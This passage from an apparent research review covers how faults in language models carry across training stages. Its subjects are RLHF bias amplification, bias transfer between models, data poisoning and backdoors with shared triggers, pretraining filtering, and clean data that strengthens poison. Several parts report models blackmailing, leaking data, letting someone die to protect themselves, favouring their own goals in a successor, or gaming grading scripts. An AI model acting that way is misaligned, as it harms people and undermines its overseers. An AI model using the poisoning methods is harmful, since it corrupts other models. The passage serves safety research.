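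Hahm and colleagues ran most of their further tests with best-of-N sampling. In this method the language model generates N answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, so the language model's weights don't change.

| Language model | Source of the reward model's preference data | Method | Bias rate before | Bias rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link between bias and quality | Its own answers | PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
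| Strong link | Its own answers | Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Strong link on all prompts, no trigger | Its own answers | Best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak link | Its own answers | Best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible link | Its own answers | Best of 16 | Not amplified | Not amplified |
| Clean Qwen 4B | The biased model's answers | PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Clean Llama 3B | The biased model's answers | PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

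The most important control is the negligible-link model, in which answers with and without the bias were about equally good. Selecting its highest-scoring answers did not make the bias more common, so the growth in the other cases came from the bias's link with quality, not from the bias alone. The researchers didn't repeat this control with PPO or DPO, which can shift a model's answers much further than choosing among 16 does.

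A biased reward model and a biased language model can each do harm alone. The biased reward model made clean language models somewhat more biased, at least in the versions that gave the best answers. The researchers also paired a biased language model with four outside reward models that gave lower scores to mentions of AI when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-N sampling still amplified the bias, because the biased model's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI. The rise to 100% with both faults suggests that they also compound, but the models and methods differed too much to measure the joint effect.

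### When a reward amplifies a bias

*Alignment Tampering* describes one case of a more general rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives this rule for models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Such agreement initially grows if it has positive covariance with the reward, meaning that the pre-RLHF model's answers that agree tend to get higher rewards, and shrinks if the covariance is negative.

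The rule follows from the optimum of RLHF. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that show the behaviour, and let g be the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of the others. For light training, where β is large,

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) · g / β

The behaviour grows if g is positive and shrinks if it is negative. g can be positive even if the reward model doesn't reward the behaviour itself. For example, if biased answers earn 2 points more for quality and lose half a point for the bias, g is 1.5. Outside reward models that give no extra points for the word "AI" could therefore still amplify its use.

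The factor p(1 − p) makes growth slow for a very rare behaviour and fastest at 50%. With p = 0.2, g = 1.5 and β = 10, the share rises by about 2.4 percentage points. Heavier training requires the full formula, and the share can even fall instead of rising. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring answers, so a bias that raises the average score would still disappear if those answers lacked it.

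The PPO runs in *Alignment Tampering* were close to that extreme, with β = 0.001. Their reward model scored answers that mentioned AI an average of 0.61 points higher, even when the content was otherwise similar. At the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of such answers by e⁶¹⁰, so the KL penalty barely restrained the bias. The DPO run used a more ordinary β of 0.1 and reached the same rate.

This is less certain to happen in models that nobody has engineered. Hahm and colleagues created the link between bias and quality by making the unbiased answers unhelpful and harmful, and they say that whether the effect emerges in standard training remains an open question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives some reason to expect that it does. In its experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested. Preference training can therefore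 amplify sycophancy that SFT has already brought out.

Even a weak link between bias and answer quality may be enough to amplify the bias. In the weak-link experiment, the biased answers were only slightly better, yet the bias rate tripled under best-of-N sampling. Hahm and colleagues also mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew about as much as it did with the original biased dataset.

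### Attempts to break the link

Three reward-model designs meant to resist misleading features did not solve the problem. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the bias rate still reached 100%, and the model's answers beat the original model's more than 90% of the time. InfoRM and RRM held the bias rate to 59% and 67%, but the model won only 64% and 70% of these comparisons.

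Collecting new preference data from the trained model worked better, though slowly. In each round, the researchers retrained the reward model on new data, then restarted the language model from its original weights. By the fifth round, the bias grew much less. Almost every answer in the new pairs mentioned AI, so mentioning AI could no longer explain why one answer was preferred. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

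This trade-off may be harsher than a developer would normally face, because the model had learned to write so few good answers without the bias. The formula suggests that a developer could either add good unbiased answers from elsewhere, which would shrink the reward gap, or subtract a penalty from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. Both remedies require the developer to know which bias to look for.

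### Models trained on other models' answers

Faults can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used Llama models with opposite leans as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo student models then trained on those answers. None of the questions required an opinion, but students whose teachers had opposite leans also leaned in opposite directions after training. This held for every student model, question set and attribute tested (party, education and religion).

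That result shows that a bias can persist across models, and another from the same experiments suggests that it might also grow. When one group's opinions made up more than half of the training answers, the finished model usually expressed them even more often than they appeared in the data. If each model wrote the training data for the next, a modest majority opinion could in principle become nearly unanimous after a few generations.

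Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested such a chain in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and found that traits mostly did not grow stronger. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Each generation started from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text.

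With SFT on chat answers, the traits usually stayed level or faded. They rarely grew, and the growth was hard to reproduce. For superstitious optimism, the researchers took one chain of models in which the trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same first model with new random seeds. The trait didn't grow in any of the repeats. For sycophancy, the growth recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model. When the models trained on free-form documents, which resemble pretraining text more than chat answers do, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

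Roe and colleagues' result may differ from Liu and colleagues' because the two studies tested different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues mainly tested multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly, and the amplification largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Roe and colleagues tested open-ended advice, which another model scored. They also used small datasets and only 12 questions per trait, so their result doesn't rule out amplification in a commercial pipeline.

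### When preference training repeats

DPO was the exception. Roe and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same model, always marking the latest version's answers as preferred over the original model's. Traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

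RLHF and DPO share an optimum that helps explain this. Suppose 20% of a model's answers show a trait, which is odds of 1 to 4, and one round of training doubles the odds. If each later round starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the new reference model, the odds double each time. After five rounds they are 8 to 1, so 89% of answers show the trait. A round that restarts from the original model gives odds of only 1 to 2, or 33%, however many rounds came before. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds if the reference model is updated too.

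This calculation assumes that every round favours the trait equally. Roe and colleagues built that assumption into their preference pairs, which represent users who consistently like the newest model's style. The assumption is plausible for flattery but much less so for a hidden backdoor, which users rarely see.

When successive rounds of training have different aims, the effect of later rounds on earlier ones varies. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on several preferences in turn with DPO. Later training weakened the earlier preference, left it stable, changed it for some pairs but not others, or strengthened it, depending on how the preferences were related, how strong their training signals were and which came first. Direct opposition between the gradients explained little of this variation.

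### Poisoning two stages

Deliberate attacks provide the clearest test of whether faults compound across training stages. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that the models complied with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. They poisoned the SFT data, the preference data or both, using the same trigger.

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the SFT data made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time, and clean DPO or PPO then cut that rate to near zero. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded that an attack on SFT poses little danger to a model that also goes through preference training.

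The table shows what happened in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model when the DPO data could also contain poison.

| SFT refusals poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call these effects additive because poison at each stage raises the final success rate, but the term is a little loose. SFT poison alone achieved nothing after clean DPO, so if the effects simply added up, it would contribute nothing to a combined attack either. Yet poisoning a little SFT data and 1% of the preference pairs worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone. Poisoned preference data were enough for a strong attack, and SFT poison made them more effective.

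The improvement from 92.8% to 100% is also modest, and the comparison is uneven. The researchers treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same total budget as 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. For the 4,500 SFT refusals, 0.5% is only about 23 examples.

The effect was much larger with PPO. Neither attack worked alone, even with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned, but together they succeeded in every model except the smallest, where they failed even at 10%.

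The difference between DPO and PPO probably comes from how they learn, although the researchers leave the theory to later work. DPO trains on pairs of written answers, so a poisoned pair shows the model the harmful answer directly. PPO can reward only answers the model itself writes, so if the model refuses every request containing the trigger, a poisoned reward model has no harmful answer to reward. Poisoned SFT data makes the model write some harmful answers, and the poisoned reward model then keeps PPO from training them away.

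### Faults that don't work together

Two faults in the same pipeline don't necessarily compound. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated separate attackers who used different triggers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. After poisoned DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, neither trigger had much effect.

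The strong joint attacks therefore depended on a shared trigger. A single attacker can arrange that, but two accidental faults would match only by chance or because they had a common cause, such as a language model and a reward model inheriting the same bias from the same base model.

A clean stage can also keep a fault from reaching later stages, as clean DPO mostly did when it came between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to stop and carried over into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned. These experiments give strong evidence of compounding but only weak evidence of reactivation, which was tested only in the run with clean DPO.

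### Why clean DPO worked here

Clean DPO's success is surprising because DPO almost always failed to remove planted cue-following in the 2026 comparison of five training algorithms. The difference may come from how closely the preference data match the inputs and behaviour that need to change.

The coverage of the training data does explain some results. Sanderson and colleagues took their clean data from a public set of harmlessness comparisons, which didn't contain the trigger but did cover harmful requests and favoured safer answers to them. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that DPO on safety data left in place a backdoor that acted through computer commands. Nguyen likewise found that DPO changed a model's predictions about harmful requests only when the preference data compared examples of an assistant's conduct.

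But poor coverage can't explain why DPO failed to remove cue-following. The data in that comparison contained the cues that set off the bad behaviour, with correct answers as the preferred ones, so they matched the fault more closely than the harmlessness data matched the backdoor. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO on exactly the right questions left a political lean nearly intact when the preferred answers were evenly split between the parties. The data have to cover the inputs that trigger the behaviour, and the preferred answers have to counter it.

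How firmly the model had learned the fault may matter more. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with at most 180 poisoned refusals, in a dataset where thousands of other refusals taught the model to refuse the same kind of request, so clean DPO only had to strengthen a habit the model already had. The cue-following models, by contrast, had trained three times on a large set of questions with cues, until they followed the cue almost every time. The correct answer also differed between questions, so no single habit like refusal could replace the fault.

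These explanations are untested, because the two projects also differed in their models, data and type of fault. To test them directly, researchers could plant the same backdoor using different numbers of examples, then run DPO on data that cover the trigger, cover only the type of request, or cover neither.

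## Changing the data earlier in training

Later training does not reliably remove a fault, so developers might do better to stop the model from learning it. They could remove harmful text from the training data, add examples of good behaviour, or label text as good or bad so that the model learns the difference.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early case for marking training text. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters and tried to keep them from using offensive language, leaking personal information and writing badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the corpus, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models still learned from the bad text, but they rarely imitated it after a "good" marker. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell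 from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

For other models, only the last 50% or 10% of the pretraining text contained markers. These models ended up worse on all three tasks than models trained with markers throughout. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that got markers later also got fewer of them.

Korbak and colleagues also tried discarding the worst documents. This reduced the faults about as well as marking did, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method they tested.

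### Removing a subject from the corpus

Filtering can work much better when the target is a body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a fairly harmless set of related facts as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject.

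The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. A less strict version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier and removed only about 5% of all midtraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on biology questions that didn't list possible answers.

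The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best such safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Fine-tuning could undo circuit breaking because the suppressed knowledge was still in the model, but the filtered models had little to recover.

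Ten thousand steps is not much training for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

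Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour, which is a more serious limit for biases. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose training data had been cleaned of toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because a scientific procedure depends on precise facts from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone. Most social biases also require little special knowledge.

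Like the scientific procedure, a backdoor may depend on a small set of documents. But those documents are harder to filter out, because a developer can search for biological terms but not for a trigger they don't know.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Developers can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same kind of web text, and for some models added synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AIs facing difficult choices. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The AIs chose well in one version of the documents and badly in the other.

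Each model had to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The base model with no added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The rate fell by about as much, from 40% to 6%, on questions about situations the documents weren't written to cover.

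Removing text about AI helped less, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions. It removes examples of AIs behaving well along with examples of them behaving badly, so the model has little to guide how it behaves.

All the models then had the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The table shows how often they chose the bad action on the first set of questions. The post-trained models had no system prompt, the standing instruction developers usually put before a conversation.

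| Added documents | When the model saw them | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, with AI text removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Just after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
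| Badly behaved AIs | Just after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Including documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training gave the base model an advantage of 35.5 percentage points. After SFT and DPO, 21.7 points remained, or about 61% of the advantage. With a system prompt that identified the model as an AI assistant, 81% remained. When the documents appeared only in midtraining, 28% remained without a system prompt.

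The results for documents about badly behaved AIs complicate the idea that what a model learns early lasts longest. A model that saw these documents throughout training ended up behaving better than one that never saw them, while models that saw them late ended up behaving worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They had enough computing power for only one training run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

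Ordinary training can also achieve similar results. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to Olmo 3 7B, which had not seen their documents, and it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time. That model had much more training overall, so the comparison doesn't show that the documents are useless.

The benefit was also fairly narrow. Stories about kind and loyal AIs in everyday settings helped much less than documents about the risks the test covered. Post-training removed most of the documents' effect on personality tests. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

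### Good behaviour can be trained away too

Late training can be a weak way to instil good behaviour as well as to remove bad behaviour. If a few thousand examples can teach a model to behave well, further training on a similar number of other examples may undo that, even unintentionally.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports tests on versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained on answers written by Claude. The answers expressed a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less attached to its own survival. In simulated situations, the models could protect themselves by letting someone die or leaking data. The original Qwen model did so about 40% to 46% of the time, compared with about 10% for the version trained only with SFT.

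The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions with answers written by Qwen. At the worst point, the SFT version had lost 88% of its improvement, while a version first midtrained on documents about the same philosophy had lost only 39%. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

The model's scores on a hard science test recovered during the same training, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have seen an improvement.

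Qwen's own answers probably had this effect because they taught the model to behave as it had before. Similarly, in the replication of Sleeper Agents, teaching a pirate-talking model to speak normally brought back its backdoor. In both cases, harmless training restored earlier behaviour that a recent round of training had covered up. That earlier behaviour was worse than what replaced it, but the same kind of training could presumably restore better behaviour too.

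The order of the data mattered a lot. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers into the original alignment data, the model kept its good behaviour and nearly all its science ability.

| Training | Harmful choices | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | About 40–46% | 70% |
| Alignment data only | About 2–3% | 48% |
| Alignment data mixed with Qwen's own answers | 4% | 69% |
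| Alignment data, then Qwen's own answers | 41% | 71% |

The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. In further tests, de la Fuente and Conmy found some signs that mixing in the model's own answers also helped good behaviour survive later training, but they call these results suggestive.

The effects of late training do not always wear off this easily. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models still made bad choices about as often as they had right after post-training. They saw no sign of elasticity, the return towards pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues had predicted. But this was a weak test, because the models had already been trained on much of the same material in midtraining and SFT.

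### Why filters on SFT data fail

SFT datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so filtering them should be easier. It would also be valuable, since Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and SFT. But removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal report from June 2026, considers seven possible reasons:

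- The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
- The trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it, because the model that wrote the answers started from the same weights as the model in training. Researchers call this subliminal learning.
- The model learned what Gemini is like during pretraining, and the SFT data lead it to act as Gemini.
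- The remaining examples still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait.
- The SFT prompts don't cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- Certain prompts make the model generalise strangely, even with perfect answers.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data could remove it.

To narrow these down, the researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It doubted that the year was 2026, blackmailed people in a contrived test, and expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. In some runs the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in others from Olmo's original data or from two other companies' models.

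The blackmail and the doubts about dates persisted when Gemini had written the answers, but largely disappeared when other models had written them. The prompts were the same each time, so neither the prompts nor pretraining alone can explain these two traits. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The distress depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

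The most useful experiment compared removing examples with replacing them. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's largely removed the doubts about dates, while dropping the prompts changed almost nothing. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 role-play prompts.

Google DeepMind suggests that when a filter removes the obvious examples of a trait, the model still learns it from similar behaviour elsewhere in the data. It could not tell whether the model learns from mild examples of the trait or from a more general impression of what kind of assistant it should be. Replacing the examples may work better than removing them because it shows the model what to do instead. That would also fit the results of Tice and colleagues, who found that adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

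Changing the source of the answers can have side effects. Models trained on Olmo's answers were also less likely to notice that they had an opportunity for blackmail. They still blackmailed less often when they did notice, so lost ability probably explains only part of the drop. Including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail again.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

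Diluting bad data with good data can strengthen the bad data's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, a Qwen model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the same first name. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in response to requests that did not include the name. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that included the name and to none that didn't.

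The extra training time does not explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Nor does subliminal learning, since the pattern also appeared without it:

| Experiment | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists: answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Obsolete bird names: answers like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks: misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
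| Altered images of digits: wrong classifications | 10% | 61% |

All the rates are for inputs containing the trigger. In the cheating experiment, the trigger was an instruction to focus only on passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions to bad examples so that the model will behave well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues had already found that this can leave misalignment that depends on the instruction, and the new result suggests that clean examples can make that misalignment worse.

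The rhyming model shows how this could happen. Suppose every poisoned example is a question about tides that contains a date and gets an answer in verse. The model could learn to associate verse with either tides or dates. If it learns to associate verse with tides, a dated question about cooking will get prose, and the backdoor will seem not to work. If undated questions about tides with prose answers are then added, the topic no longer reliably predicts verse. The model learns to associate verse with dates instead, and the dated question about cooking gets verse.

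Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task shapes the whole prompt while the trigger is only a name. The model therefore links the trait to the task unless something prevents it.

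With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is zero and L stays at 0.03. The experiments showed the same pattern. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German.

The regression doesn't explain why a Gemma model learned the backdoor without any clean data when given 50,000 or more poisoned lists. The experiments also used small models, mostly trained with LoRA, and didn't include pretraining.

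Filtering can still work if it removes enough of the poison. The Qwen model did not learn the backdoor from fewer than about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. But a batch of data isn't necessarily safe just because a model trained on that batch alone behaves well. The risk could also arise by accident when developers combine answers from several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other models' answers as the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing the data, developers remove templates and other features that reveal where each answer came from, but they have not tested this.
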